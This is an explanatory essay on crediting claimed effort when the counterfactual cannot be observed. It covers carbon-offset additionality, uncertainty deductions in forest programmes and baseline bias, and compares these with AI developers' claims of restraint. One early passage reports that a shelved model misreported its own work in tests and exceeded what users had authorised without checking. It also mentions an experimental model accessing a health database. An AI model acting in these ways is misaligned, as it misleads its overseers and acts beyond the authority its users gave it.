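# Discounting claimed effort when the counterfactual cannot be established: carbon crediting and AI restraint

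## Why claimed effort is hard to credit

A party that asks for credit for an effort is claiming that things would have gone worse without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so whoever grants the credit has to rely on an estimate, often one supplied by the claimant. Carbon crediting programmes, which reward projects for preventing or removing greenhouse gas emissions, have struggled with this problem for more than two decades. The same problem now arises in AI, where developers announce that they have delayed or withheld systems and outsiders have to decide how much credit to give them.

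The wind farm at Jangi, in the Indian state of Gujarat, illustrates this problem in carbon crediting. The 91.8-megawatt (MW) farm dates from 2011 and earns carbon credits under a United Nations programme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Climate Neutral Now's *Jangi 91.8 MW wind farm in Gujarat*, a listing on a UN platform for carbon offsets, justifies the credits on the grounds that power plants burning mainly fossil fuel would otherwise have generated the same electricity. But *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) compares Jangi with a wind farm completed the same year, ten miles away at Surajbari, without any carbon subsidy. The Surajbari farm has a capacity of only 7.5 MW. Its site is three miles farther from the nearest electrical substation and has poorer wind, which reduces the power generated per installed megawatt by about 5%. Large wind farms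 are also cheaper to build and run per unit of power, so Jangi should have been more profitable. If investors thought Surajbari worth building without a carbon subsidy, they would very likely have built Jangi without one too.

This conclusion is inferred from profitability, so a hidden advantage at Surajbari, such as cheap land or an unusually generous customer, could invalidate it. Calel and colleagues therefore repeated their comparisons among farms in the same village, farms with turbines from the same manufacturer, and farms with the same type of developer, and found the same overall pattern. They estimate that at least 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind projects went to farms in Jangi's position.

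On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what its users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the company's bar for safety and alignment. This appears to be *restraint*, meaning that a developer or government forgoes, delays or limits AI development or deployment that was otherwise possible. Yet a model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because an experimental model had accessed an Australian health database. A company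 with no particular concern for safety might have held the model back to protect its sales and reputation. An outsider cannot tell from the announcement whether those motives would have been enough on their own.

### The terms

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the effort or incentive in question. One can estimate it but never observe it. The *baseline* is the estimate against which a programme or reviewer measures the effort. An effort is *additional*, or has *additionality*, if it would not have happened without the incentive or commitment credited for it, which is the revenue from carbon credits for Jangi and would be whatever safety commitment the company wants outsiders to recognise for OpenAI.

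In carbon markets, a *credit* is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or for an amount of other greenhouse gases with the same warming effect. For AI, credit more loosely means the recognition a reviewer gives a claim. *Over-crediting* means issuing more credit than the effort's effect justifies.

Let B be the baseline emissions, K the counterfactual emissions and A the actual emissions. The programme credits B − A, but the true effect is K − A, so the over-crediting is (B − A) − (K − A) = B − K. Because this difference does not depend on A, an auditor can measure actual emissions perfectly and still leave over-crediting of any size uncorrected. Correcting it would require knowing K, the emissions in a situation that never occurred.

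The CDM usually computes a wind farm's baseline by multiplying the electricity the farm generates by the average emissions per megawatt-hour of the power plants on the regional grid. A farm that generates 100,000 megawatt-hours in a year on a grid that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour therefore earns 90,000 credits. This assumes that, without the farm, ordinary grid power would have supplied the same amount of electricity. If the developer would have built the farm without the credits, the counterfactual already includes the farm, so K equals A and all 90,000 credits are over-crediting.

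The choice of baseline matters just as much for AI. If the baseline is an October release, every month that GPT-6.1 Astra stays off the market looks like restraint. But if any competent company would have spent four months repairing a model with these faults before selling it, the first four months of delay earn no credit.

### How a crediting programme works

Governments created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and it laid the foundation for today's carbon credits. It let industrialised countries meet part of their emission targets by paying for cheaper reductions in developing countries. The CDM has issued 2.4 billion credits so far, according to *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025). It no longer accepts new applications, and a successor under the Paris Agreement is to take over its role and some of its credits.

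To enter a project in the programme, its developer submits a design document that describes the project and argues that it is additional. An authority in the host country (in India, the environment ministry) evaluates the document, an accredited independent auditor checks it, and the CDM's Executive Board decides whether to register the project. Once the project is running, the developer monitors its performance, an auditor verifies the figures, and the UN issues one credit for each tonne of verified reductions. The developer sells the credits to buyers, who use each one to justify a tonne of their own emissions.

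That last step makes a false claim harmful as well as wasteful. Romm and colleagues give the example of a Germany that must cut its emissions by 100 million tonnes. It pays for a renewable energy plant in Cambodia that should save 10 million, and then needs to cut only 90 million at home. If the Cambodian plant would have been built without German money, the world gets a reduction of 90 million tonnes instead of the promised 100 million. An ordinary subsidy to a project that did not need it only misdirects money, but an offset also permits somebody else to pollute, as Calel and colleagues stress.

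None of the parties has much reason to prevent this. The developer gains from a high baseline, knows far more about the project's finances than any official, and generally hires the auditor. Buyers could insist on better credits, but Romm and colleagues observe that every credit counts for a full tonne whatever its quality, which gives buyers a reason to prefer cheap ones.

### The pass-fail test and its two errors

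The CDM's Executive Board decides on additionality by a *pass-fail test*, which credits a claim in full or not at all. For renewable energy, the developer calculates the project's internal rate of return, roughly the yearly yield on the money invested, with and without revenue from carbon credits. If the return clears a benchmark only with that revenue, the Board treats the credits as the reason for the project, and the project passes.

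If the benchmark were 12%, for example, a project that yields 10% without credits and 13% with them would pass. A project that yields 12.5% without credits would fail, since investors would have wanted it anyway. But its developer could bring that figure down to 11.8%, and pass, by forecasting slightly weaker winds or slightly higher costs. Calel and colleagues report that, in practice, design documents often rest on subjective arguments or leave out the data behind their calculations, and that even when the data are included, the authorities in charge of registration cannot verify the results. They add that the method would be questionable even with honest figures, because it assumes that renewable power would hardly have grown without the credits.

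A pass-fail test can go wrong in two ways. The reviewer can credit a project that would have gone ahead anyway, so the buyer of the credits emits more and nobody emits less. Or the reviewer can refuse a project that needed the money, so it never goes ahead and the reduction is lost. Making the test stricter makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. If the Board in the example passed only projects that yield less than 9% without credits, it would reject the developer who understated the forecast return as 11.8%, but also the honest developer at 10%, whose project depended on the credits.

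Better information, which is available for some projects, would reduce both errors but not eliminate them. Romm and colleagues cite an investigation of the CDM by the US Government Accountability Office, which concluded in 2008 that nobody can know with certainty whether any given project is additional.

### Doubt about size and doubt about cause

A reviewer may doubt both how large a claimed effect was and whether the effort caused it at all. Treating these two doubts alike will lead to mistakes.

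Suppose two projects, Northern and Southern, each claim to have cut emissions by 100 tonnes. Everyone agrees that the Northern project happened only because of the credits, but its meters are poor, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 60 to 100 tonnes, with a best estimate of 80. The Southern project has perfect meters, which show a reduction of 100 tonnes, but there is a one-in-five chance that it would have gone ahead without the credits. Its true effect is therefore either 100 tonnes or nothing, which also averages 80 tonnes.

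Northern and Southern have the same average, 80 tonnes, but differ in almost every other way. Better meters would narrow the range for Northern but would be a waste of money at Southern. A cautious reviewer can credit Northern with 60 tonnes and be sure of not crediting too much. For Southern the only safe figure is zero, since any credit is too much if the project made no difference. If the reviewer credits each with the average of 80, the error at Northern is at most 20 tonnes, while at Southern it is 20 tonnes if the project was additional and 80 if it was not.

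Both doubts can apply to the same claim. If a project has Northern's meters and Southern's one-in-five chance of going ahead regardless, and the two doubts are independent, its expected effect is 0.8 × 80, or 64 tonnes.

Jangi's record shows that a programme can measure reductions carefully without resolving the doubt about what caused them. Before the project started, its developer had to forecast the reductions. ClimatePartner's *Using Gujarat's potential for wind energy*, a page from a company that sells credits, gives the forecast as 254,527 tonnes a year. Credits were then issued for verified performance. UNFCCC's *Jangi 91.8 MW wind farm in Gujarat*, an entry in the register of the UN climate convention, shows 525,437 credits for June 2018 to December 2020. Two earlier UNFCCC entries show 441,053 for May 2016 to May 2018 and 458,734 for January 2014 to April 2016. The total is 1,425,224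 credits over seven years, or about 204,000 a year, a fifth below the forecast. Reviewers checked the claims closely enough that, for the most recent of these periods, the register lists five earlier submissions they marked incomplete. But all this work measured what the turbines did, and more monitoring reports would not help answer the question in the Surajbari comparison, which is whether the turbines would have been there anyway.

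Romm and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis that matched CDM projects at Chinese manufacturers with data on the firms. It concluded that the wrong projects can receive credits even if officials monitor investments and baseline emissions almost perfectly, because firms know more about their own plans and profits than officials do.

In borderline cases, a payment causes only part of the claimed effort. When a programme pays a landowner to leave trees standing, Romm and colleagues ask, how does anyone know that the landowner would have felled them, and what if the plan was to fell only half? If the plan was to fell half, the payment caused something, though less than the landowner claims. *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the wind study, allows for a similar possibility, that a developer would have built a smaller wind farm without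 the subsidy. The reviewer then has to estimate how much of the effort was additional. Better meters still don't help, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the payment.

### Discounts and self-set commitments

The alternative to passing or failing a claim is to credit part of it. Here, a *discount* is any rule that credits less than the full claim, and the *crediting rate* is the fraction credited, so a 30% discount means a crediting rate of 0.7. This is different from discounting in economics, which values a dollar next year below a dollar today.

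Suppose 100 projects like Southern apply, each claiming 100 tonnes, and 80 of them are additional, but nobody can tell which. The *additional share*, the fraction of a group of claims that is additional, is then 0.8. A reviewer who approves every project issues 10,000 credits for 8,000 tonnes of real reductions, and one who rejects every project issues none. A reviewer who credits every project at a rate of 0.8 issues 8,000 credits, which is the correct total, but every project receives the wrong amount. Each gets 80 credits, when the 80 additional projects should get 100 and the other 20 should get none.

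Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the credits are for and where the figure of 0.8 came from. The additional share is itself an estimate of a counterfactual, so a discount does not remove the original difficulty. It can, however, move the difficulty from the single project to a group of projects, where comparisons like those Calel and colleagues made are easier to make. It is much less clear that such groups exist for AI restraint, where the decisions are few and unlike one another.

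AI restraint also has no system of tradable credits. The closer model is *pledge-and-review*, in which states set their own commitments and report their own progress, and others assess the reports. The reviewers have no credits to withhold, so they would have to apply any discount in the assessment itself.

Over-crediting could still do damage under such an arrangement. A government that believes a rival's account of its restraint may relax its demands or ask less of its own developers, much as Germany cuts less at home because of the plant in Cambodia. If OpenAI eventually releases GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders will learn how long the model was delayed, but they still won't know whether a safety commitment caused the delay unless evidence from inside the company shows what its managers would have done without one.

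## Deductions for measurement uncertainty

Because the Northern project had poor meters, its true reduction could be anywhere between 60 and 100 tonnes, and a cautious reviewer could credit it with 60. With an *uncertainty deduction*, a programme applies the same caution by formula, computing a discount from the statistical error in measuring an effect. Forest programmes widely use these deductions because they have to estimate emissions from satellite images and sample plots instead of reading a meter.

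Neeff (2021), in *What is the risk of overestimating emission reductions from forests*, notes that the international guidance for national greenhouse gas inventories calls for estimates that are neither too high nor too low, as far as anyone can judge. Crediting programmes deliberately use conservative estimates instead, because over-crediting permits extra emissions. The CDM's rules have required conservative estimates since 2001.

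### From an estimate to a deduction

A country that wants credit for protecting its forests estimates its emissions for a past reference period and for the period for which it claims credit. Each time, it multiplies the area of forest lost by the carbon released per hectare. The past estimate is the baseline, which forest programmes call the reference level, and the claimed reduction is the baseline minus the later estimate.

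Take a country with a reference level of 10 million tonnes a year and actual emissions of 7 million, so that it claims 3 million. Suppose that each of the two estimates is 20% uncertain. By convention this means that its 90% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value nine times out of ten, extends 20% to either side. The half-widths are then 2.0 million and 1.4 million tonnes. The two errors partly cancel in the subtraction, because the country uses the same figures for carbon per hectare in both periods. With a correlation of 0.4 between them, the half-width for the difference is

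√(2.0² + 1.4² − 2 × 0.4 × 2.0 × 1.4) = 1.93 million tonnes.

Two estimates that are each 20% uncertain give a claimed reduction that is 64% uncertain, because subtracting one from the other removes most of the quantity but little of the error. The percentages come from a scenario in Neeff, with tonnages added.

The programme must now decide how much risk of over-crediting it will tolerate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the half-width of a 90% interval equals 1.645 standard deviations, so one standard deviation here is 1.17 million tonnes. Crediting the best estimate of 3 million carries a 50% risk that the true reduction is smaller. To bring the risk down to 5%, the programme has to credit an amount 1.645 standard deviations lower, which is 1.07 million. In general,

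deduction = z × half-width ÷ 1.645,

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the tolerated risk. For the country in the example, the results are as follows.

| Tolerated risk of over-crediting | z | Deduction | Credited (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 3.00 |
| 40% | 0.253 | 9.9% | 2.70 |
| 30% | 0.524 | 20.5% | 2.39 |
| 25% | 0.674 | 26.4% | 2.21 |
| 20% | 0.842 | 32.9% | 2.01 |
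| 10% | 1.282 | 50.1% | 1.50 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 64.3% | 1.07 |

Every row uses the same data, yet the largest award is almost three times the smallest. The deduction can be calculated statistically once somebody has chosen the risk, but that choice is a matter of policy, and programmes have chosen very differently. According to Neeff, the Verified Carbon Standard, a large private programme, uses a 5% risk. Accounting under the Kyoto Protocol normally uses the best estimate, which carries a 50% risk, and moves to 25% only when reviewers have to correct a country's figures.

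### Formulas and bands in current standards

The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) issues credits to national and regional governments for protecting forests. REDD+ is the UN's label for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. ART's rulebook is The REDD+ Environmental Excellence Standard (TREES), and Rainforest Foundation US counts programmes in 27 jurisdictions, which cover a quarter of the world's tropical forests. Winrock International's *REDD+ Uncertainty Training* gives the deduction in version 2.0 of the standard, from 2021, as

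deduction rate = 0.524417 × half-width of the 90% interval ÷ 1.645006,

with the half-width expressed as a percentage of the estimate. For the country in the example this comes to 0.524 × 64.3% ÷ 1.645, or 20.5%. ART would withhold 615,000 tonnes and credit about 2.39 million, before its separate deductions for other risks.

The constant 0.524 is the value of z for a tolerated risk of 30%. By writing it into the formula, ART accepted that a programme with unbiased estimates will receive too many credits in three cases out of ten. ART released version 3.0 in June 2026. Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, had objected in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard* that a risk factor of this kind appeared to cut the deduction by more than two thirds. That matches the 2.0 formula, which deducts 32% of the half-width,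 whereas a formula with a tolerated risk of 5% would deduct all of it.

The Carbon Fund of the World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF), which pays countries for verified reductions, sets deductions by uncertainty band instead of using a continuous formula. FCPF (2020) guidelines define uncertainty the same way, as the relative half-width of the 90% interval. The Fund's deductions, as listed by Winrock International, are much smaller than those from the TREES 2.0 formula for the same uncertainty.

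| Uncertainty of the reduction | Carbon Fund deduction | TREES 2.0 deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 0% | 0 to 4.8% |
| 15 to 30% | 4% | 4.8 to 9.6% |
| 30 to 60% | 8% | 9.6 to 19.1% |
| 60 to 100% | 12% | 19.1 to 31.9% |
| Above 100% | 15% | above 31.9% |

The country in the example falls in the 12% band and would receive 2.64 million credits. Under the bell-curve assumption, the bands imply that the Fund tolerates a risk of between 33% and 42% for uncertainties from 15% to 100%. Above 100%, the deduction stops growing and the risk rises towards 50%, the level for an undiscounted claim.

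The two standards diverge most where the evidence is weakest. Suppose the country had cut its emissions from 10 million tonnes to only 9 million, with everything else the same. The half-width would be 2.09 million tonnes, more than twice the claimed reduction of 1 million. The Carbon Fund would credit 850,000 tonnes and TREES about 334,000, while a programme with a 5% risk would credit nothing. This gap may soon matter to countries, since FCPF (2025) describes a plan to move programmes from the Fund's standard to ART's.

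The Fund calls its bands *conservativeness factors*, a term that also appears in draft CDM guidance from 2008. A conservativeness factor is a multiplier, read from a table of uncertainty bands, that makes an estimate more cautious. A 12% deduction corresponds to a factor of 0.88. The Kyoto Protocol's adjustment procedure, which international review teams applied to national inventories, uses the 25th and 75th percentiles of the recalculated estimate. One can derive factors from these percentiles in the same way as the deductions above. If an estimate is 30% uncertain, its standard deviation is 18.2%, and the 25th percentile lies 0.674 standard deviations, or 12.3%, below the median. The reviewer would therefore multiply the estimate by about 0.88 if the danger is that it is too high, as with a baseline, or by about 1.12 if the danger is that it is too low, as with a country's current emissions.

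With bands, the reviewer does not have to do this calculation for every case, and nobody has to argue over whether the uncertainty is 35% or 45%. But the deduction jumps at each boundary. Under the Carbon Fund's rules, a programme that reduces its uncertainty from 61% to 59% gains four percentage points of credit, while one that reduces it from 95% to 65% gains nothing.

### How uncertain the estimates are

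Neeff collected the uncertainties reported by 18 countries with programmes in the Carbon Fund. Most countries knew the average carbon density of their forests to within 5 to 15%. Most could measure the area of forest lost to within 20%, but the area gained only to within 10 to 40%. Estimates of total historical emissions were 10 to 30% uncertain in more than half the countries. Emissions from forest degradation were harder to estimate, with uncertainties mostly between 40 and 60%, because satellite images show thinning less clearly than clearing.

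These figures probably make the field look better than it is. The countries had technical assistance, a common rulebook, reviewers and the prospect of payment, and Neeff calls them a best case. The figures also describe the uncertainty of emissions, but the deduction depends on the uncertainty of the reduction, which is larger. Most of the programmes expected to cut emissions by 10 to 40% of the reference level, a range that includes both versions of the example above.

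Neeff proposes discounts of 9% to 44%. His full table runs from 1.5%, for a reduction that is 10% uncertain and a tolerated risk of 40%, to 70%, for a reduction that is 70% uncertain and a tolerated risk of 5%. The variation again comes as much from the tolerated risk as from the uncertainty of the reduction. At an uncertainty of 60%, the discount is 9.2% for a programme that accepts a 40% risk and 60% for one that accepts a 5% risk.

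Countries compute their own uncertainty, so a country can reduce its deduction by leaving out a source of error, which narrows the interval it reports. Winrock International cites a 2024 review by Butler and colleagues, in which 91% of participating countries reported the uncertainty of their area measurements, but only 4 to 14% reported the uncertainty in carbon per hectare or in the equations that convert tree measurements into biomass. A country that begins to report every source of error may therefore have a wider interval at first and receive fewer credits.

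TREES 2.0 requires countries to combine their sources of error by simulation, with at least 10,000 runs, but it exempts the biomass equations. The uncertainty is the spread of the results across runs, which stabilizes as the number of runs grows. A country that mistakenly reports the error in the average of all the runs can make its reported uncertainty as small as it likes by adding runs.

Auditors can catch some of this. In April 2026, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM, 2026) made its quality approval of TREES 2.0 credits for carbon absorbed by forests conditional on further checks. In their public reports, auditors must compare key inputs with other credible sources. If a country used sampling, they must also assess whether the sampling was either demonstrably conservative or accurate, with all potential sources of uncertainty captured.

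### Paying for better measurement

A deduction that shrinks as uncertainty falls gives a country an incentive to measure better. The strength of this incentive depends partly on whether the country can recover credits it lost to earlier deductions.

Suppose the country in the first example claims 3 million tonnes in each of five years and loses 615,000 of them to the deduction each time. In the fifth year it considers a new forest inventory that would halve its uncertainty and therefore its deduction. If past deductions are final, the inventory earns the country about 307,000 extra credits, worth $3.1 million at an assumed price of $10. If the better carbon figures also apply to the earlier years and the programme returns the excess deductions, the gain is 1.54 million credits, worth $15.4 million. If the inventory cost $5 million, the country would commission it only under the second rule.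 When deductions are final, a country that has put off the work also has less reason to do it, because less of the crediting period remains in which to benefit.

Winrock International reports that TREES 2.0 allows deducted credits to be recovered within a crediting period if the cumulative uncertainty falls. It can fall partly without new measurements, because independent errors in different years partly cancel. But an error in the estimated carbon per hectare recurs every year, so waiting won't remove it.

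The cap on the Carbon Fund's deduction weakens the incentive to measure better. Winrock International argues that the cap lets countries report every source of error without fear of a larger penalty, and that they still have an incentive to improve. That incentive is doubtful for a country whose uncertainty is well above 100%. The country in the example with the small reduction could halve its uncertainty from 209% to about 105% and still face a 15% deduction. Neeff found that some countries had accepted the maximum discount rather than report an uncertainty for changes within forests, such as degradation.

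### Pooling

A buyer with credits from many programmes faces much less random error than the deductions on each programme suggest. Much of the error cancels in the total because some programmes overestimate their reductions and others underestimate them.

Neeff illustrates the point with four invented projects. Their estimated reductions are 50 tonnes with an uncertainty of 50%, 150 with 25%, 200 with 10%, and 100 with 15%, so the half-widths are 25, 37.5, 20 and 15 tonnes. If the errors are independent, the half-width for the total of 500 tonnes is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 51.5 tonnes, or 10%. A programme that tolerates a 5% risk for each project would deduct all four half-widths, a total of 97.5 tonnes, but one that tolerates a 5% risk for the total would deduct only 51.5.

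The same reasoning applies to the risk of over-crediting. If a discount leaves each of twenty similar-sized programmes with a one-in-three chance of receiving too many credits, the chance that more than half of them are over-credited is about 4%. Neeff concludes that deductions on every programme will understate forests' total contribution, and questions whether they are necessary where the whole portfolio can be assessed. An average discount of 20% also means 20% less funding for work that may depend on it.

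This is a good defence of the mild deductions in TREES and the Carbon Fund when errors are random. It is weaker for a buyer whose credits come from only one or two programmes, or mostly from one large one. It also fails for errors that the programmes share, such as a faulty conversion factor.

### Precise measurement against an inflated baseline

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary if the measurement were repeated, so it doesn't capture *bias*, an error that stays the same each time. Schneider and colleagues note that if the equations for converting tree measurements into biomass put carbon stocks 10% too high in both periods, the calculated reduction will also be 10% too high. More sample plots would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

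The baseline is open to a much larger bias. Under TREES 2.0, the reference period is the five years immediately before the crediting period (FAO, 2021). The reference level thus assumes that emissions would have continued at their recent average without the programme. Suppose the country in the first example measures so precisely that the half-width for its claimed reduction is only 250,000 tonnes. Its reference level is 10 million tonnes and its actual emissions are 7 million. But a fall in the price of beef has given farmers less reason to clear land, and emissions would have dropped to 8 million without any programme. The programme therefore reduced emissions by 1 million tonnes, but the country claims a reduction of 3 million.

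The claim's uncertainty is 8.3%. TREES 2.0 would deduct 2.7% (about 80,000 tonnes) and issue 2.92 million credits for 1 million tonnes of real reductions. The Carbon Fund would deduct nothing. Even a programme that tolerated a 5% risk would deduct only 250,000 tonnes and issue 2.75 million credits. The country with poor measurements but a correct baseline would receive 2.39 million credits under TREES 2.0 for a real reduction of 3 million tonnes.

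Inflating the baseline can reduce the deduction. If the country had used the correct baseline of 8 million tonnes, its claim would have been 1 million tonnes, and the same half-width would have made it 25% uncertain. The Carbon Fund would then have deducted 4%. With the inflated baseline, the half-width is a smaller percentage of a larger claim, and the Fund deducts nothing. Under the TREES formula, the deduction stays at 80,000 tonnes even though the inflated baseline triples the claim.

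Schneider and colleagues explain that inflated and deflated baselines do not cancel across a portfolio, as random measurement errors do, because no programme issues negative credits. According to Neeff, some CDM documents nonetheless appealed to the law of large numbers to justify leniency about conservativeness. Suppose two regions each emitted 100 tonnes a year in the past and take no action. Because of the weather and crop prices, emissions fall to 80 in the first and rise to 120 in the second. The two baseline errors average out to zero, but the first region earns 20 credits and the second earns none. If the second region did act and held its emissions to 110, it would still earn nothing for a real reduction of 10.

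Regions choose whether to take part, which makes the imbalance worse. Those that expect their emissions to fall anyway have more reason to join, and can sell their credits more cheaply because the credits cost them little. The draft of TREES 3.0 would have let a region start its crediting period up to four years before ART accepted its initial proposal, by which time the region could see whether its emissions had risen or fallen.

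### Extending the deduction to the baseline

Schneider and colleagues also recommend a deduction from the historical average itself. They would set its size using data on how much emissions have differed from one five-year period to the next, at a 95% confidence level. This treats a single country's baseline error as one draw from a distribution of errors that researchers can study across many countries.

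Suppose such a study found that emissions fell by more than 25% without a programme in only one case in twenty. ART would then set the baseline at 7.5 million tonnes instead of 10 million. The country with emissions of 7 million and a true effect of 1 million would claim 500,000 tonnes, so it would be under-credited by 500,000 tonnes instead of over-credited. A country that had cut its emissions to 3 million, with the same counterfactual of 8 million, would claim 4.5 million of its true 5 million. But a country that cut its emissions to 8 million, when they would otherwise have stayed at 10 million, would get nothing for 2 million tonnes of real reductions. The deduction thus favours large cuts, which are harder to explain by chance.

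This repair works only if the future resembles the past. If a worldwide fall in the price of beef slows forest clearing everywhere, the historical spread will be a poor guide. Schneider and colleagues also warn that deforestation must eventually decline, if only because the forest runs out, and that an average of past years lags behind the decline. They suggest that baselines covering longer periods should assume falling emissions.

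A buyer can therefore learn little about the quality of a programme's credits from the size of its uncertainty deduction. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative, a project of two American environmental groups and the Oeko-Institut, instead assesses the whole method of calculation. *Methodology for assessing the quality of carbon credits* (Schneider, Fallasch and colleagues, 2022) treats additionality and the robustness of the quantification as separate criteria, so accurate measurement cannot make up for doubt about whether a project caused the reductions. According to the 2025 comments on TREES, the initiative is one of several bodies that expect a baseline to be more conservative the more uncertain it is, counting uncertainty in assumptions as well as in data. By that standard, the superbly measured country would not count as 8.3% uncertain, because the assumption that clearing would continue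 at its past rate is also in doubt.

Such an assessment covers much that a confidence interval omits, but it can't be computed from measurements the way an interval can. The initiative's methodology has more than 100 evaluation points and needs experts to apply it. It mainly rates project types, because assessing more than 10,000 registered projects individually would take considerable resources. Its ratings are therefore only a partial guide to any single project. Its developers acknowledge that they used their own judgment to choose and weight the criteria.

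## Discounts for the chance that nothing was caused

An *additionality discount* reduces the credit for a claim because, as with the Southern project, the effort might have happened anyway.

### Matching total credit to total effect

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 projects like Southern were additional, and a crediting rate of 0.8 gave the correct total. More generally, suppose N projects each claim C tonnes, a share q of them is additional, and the others changed nothing. Their total effect is q × N × C tonnes. At a crediting rate of r, the programme issues r × N × C credits. The two totals match when r = q, so the crediting rate should equal the additional share. This holds only if the discount does not deter projects from applying, since that would change q.

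If the claims differ in size, q has to be the share of claimed tonnes that are additional, not the share of projects. Suppose nine small projects claim 10 tonnes each and are additional, while one large project claims 110 tonnes and is not. Nine of the ten projects are additional, but they account for only 90 of the 200 claimed tonnes, so the correct rate is 0.45. Applying a rate of 0.9 would result in 180 credits, twice the real effect.

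Luck matters little in a large group of projects. If each of 100 projects has an independent 80% chance of being additional, usually between 72 and 88 of them will be. With 10,000 projects, the range is usually 7,920 to 8,080. But a larger group does not correct a mistaken estimate of q. If the true share is 0.4, a reviewer who credits at 0.8 issues two credits for every tonne of real reductions. The chances may also not be independent, since a fall in turbine prices can make a whole group of wind farms profitable without credits at once.

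### Probability, share and dependence

"How additional" something is can refer to three different quantities: the probability that one claim is additional, the share of a group that is additional, or how much a project depends on credit revenue.

The probability that a project is additional depends on what the reviewer knows. If the reviewer knows only that Southern belongs to a group in which 80% of projects are additional, the natural figure for Southern is 0.8, though whether it is fair to judge one claim by its group is a separate question. If board minutes then show that Southern's owners had approved construction before anyone mentioned carbon credits, the probability falls almost to zero. The group's share of additional projects stays the same, because finding the minutes did not change what would have happened without credits.

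Romm and colleagues cite a 2016 study for the European Commission in which 85% of the CDM projects covered had a low likelihood of delivering additional reductions without overestimating them, and only 2% had a high likelihood. Some of the projects rated low may still have been sound, so it doesn't follow that 85% were worthless. Suppose "low" meant a probability of 0.2, "high" meant 0.9, and the remaining 13% of projects had a probability of 0.5. The expected share of sound projects would then be 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 25%.

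How much a project depends on credit revenue is a separate question from whether it is additional. Under the 12% benchmark from the earlier example, a project that yields 11.5% without credits and 12.5% with them gets only 8% of its return from credits, yet it is wholly additional because investors would have refused it otherwise. A project that yields 15% without credits and 25% with them gets 40% of its return from credits but is not additional.

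Dependence can still be useful evidence. If credits bring in little compared with a project's costs, they will seldom determine whether it goes ahead, because a small change in electricity prices or construction costs matters more. *Partial Additionality* (Newlin and Moffa, 2025) quotes the European Commission's study, which gave this as an important reason why most wind and hydropower projects were unlikely to be additional. But this evidence concerns the probability that a project is additional, and a reviewer still has to work out how strong the evidence is.

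### Estimating the additional share

To estimate q, researchers need a stand-in for what credited projects would have done without credits. In the comparison of Jangi with Surajbari, the stand-in was a similar project that went ahead without credits. Calel and colleagues made this kind of comparison systematically, using data on 1,346 Indian wind farms completed between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered with the CDM.

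They count a registered farm as non-additional if a developer built an unregistered one in the same state and year that was no larger, no windier and no closer to the grid. This avoids estimating profits. States set the price of wind power, so both farms earned the same amount per unit of electricity. For the same reasons as at Jangi, the registered farm should have been at least as profitable as the one built without credits.

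By this test, 257 of the 476 registered farms (54%) were non-additional. They accounted for about 27 million of the 53 million credits, which is the 52% given earlier. The CDM's database lacked credit figures for about half the farms, so Calel and colleagues estimated them from each farm's capacity.

The 52% is a minimum because the test misses a farm that did not need credits if nobody built an inferior one nearby in the same year. The additional share is therefore at most 48%. If the CDM had credited every farm at that rate, it would have issued about 25 million credits, which would still have been too many if any of the other 219 farms had not needed them.

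Calel and colleagues checked the test against about 200 approved projects for which they could find no matching wind farm. If developers had abandoned these projects because they were unprofitable even with credits, few should look better than farms that went ahead without credits, and only 6.8% did. The researchers also found 124 wind farms that developers built even though their applications had failed. All were non-additional by definition, but the test would have flagged only 43% of them, which suggests that it misses many other non-additional projects.

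Stricter versions of the test lower the minimum. If the unregistered farm must be 20% farther from the grid and about a sixth smaller and less windy, the credits that clearly went to non-additional farms fall from 27 million to 16 million. If it must be twice as far away, half as large and half as windy, they fall to a little over 5 million. Farms that don't fail a stricter test may still be non-additional. A reviewer who set q at 0.9 because only a tenth of the credits failed the strictest test would be wrongly assuming that the rest went to additional farms.

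The estimates change more if we assume that developers would have built smaller versions of the registered farms without credits. If each would have been only as large as the biggest inferior farm that went ahead without credits, the non-additional credits fall to 8.3 million, or about 16%, and the ceiling on q rises from 0.48 to 0.84. Calel and colleagues treat this as an extreme case, because larger wind farms are cheaper per unit of power and developers have good reason to build as large as they can.

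The simple rule also assumes that an additional project reduces emissions by exactly what it claims. If credited wind farms helped to establish an industry that later built others, they reduced emissions by more. Such effects may exist, but they would have to be very large to justify full credit. To make up for the non-additional farms, each credit issued to an additional farm would have had to reduce emissions by 2.12 tonnes. Calel and colleagues calculate that this would require the additional farms to have caused half of India's wind capacity outside the CDM.

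The estimate has to describe the projects that receive credits, which may differ from others of their kind. Calel and colleagues simulated a lottery in which the CDM registered the same number of wind farms each year but chose them at random from all those in their data. In 996 of 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to clearly non-additional farms than the CDM had. They explain that Indian officials favoured large farms in good locations, which contribute most to development, and that the CDM's Executive Board approved over 95% of requests. A reviewer who estimated q from Indian wind farms in general would therefore have been too generous to the registered ones.

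The share also varies with time and with who checked the claims. Romm and colleagues report that most renewable energy projects in carbon markets became non-additional in the 2010s, as costs fell. They also describe an audit of Joint Implementation, a sister programme of the CDM for countries that had emission targets. Of the projects approved by the largest auditing firm, 77% made implausible claims of additionality, compared with 12% of those approved by other firms. A single discount rate would have been far too high or too low for at least one of these groups.

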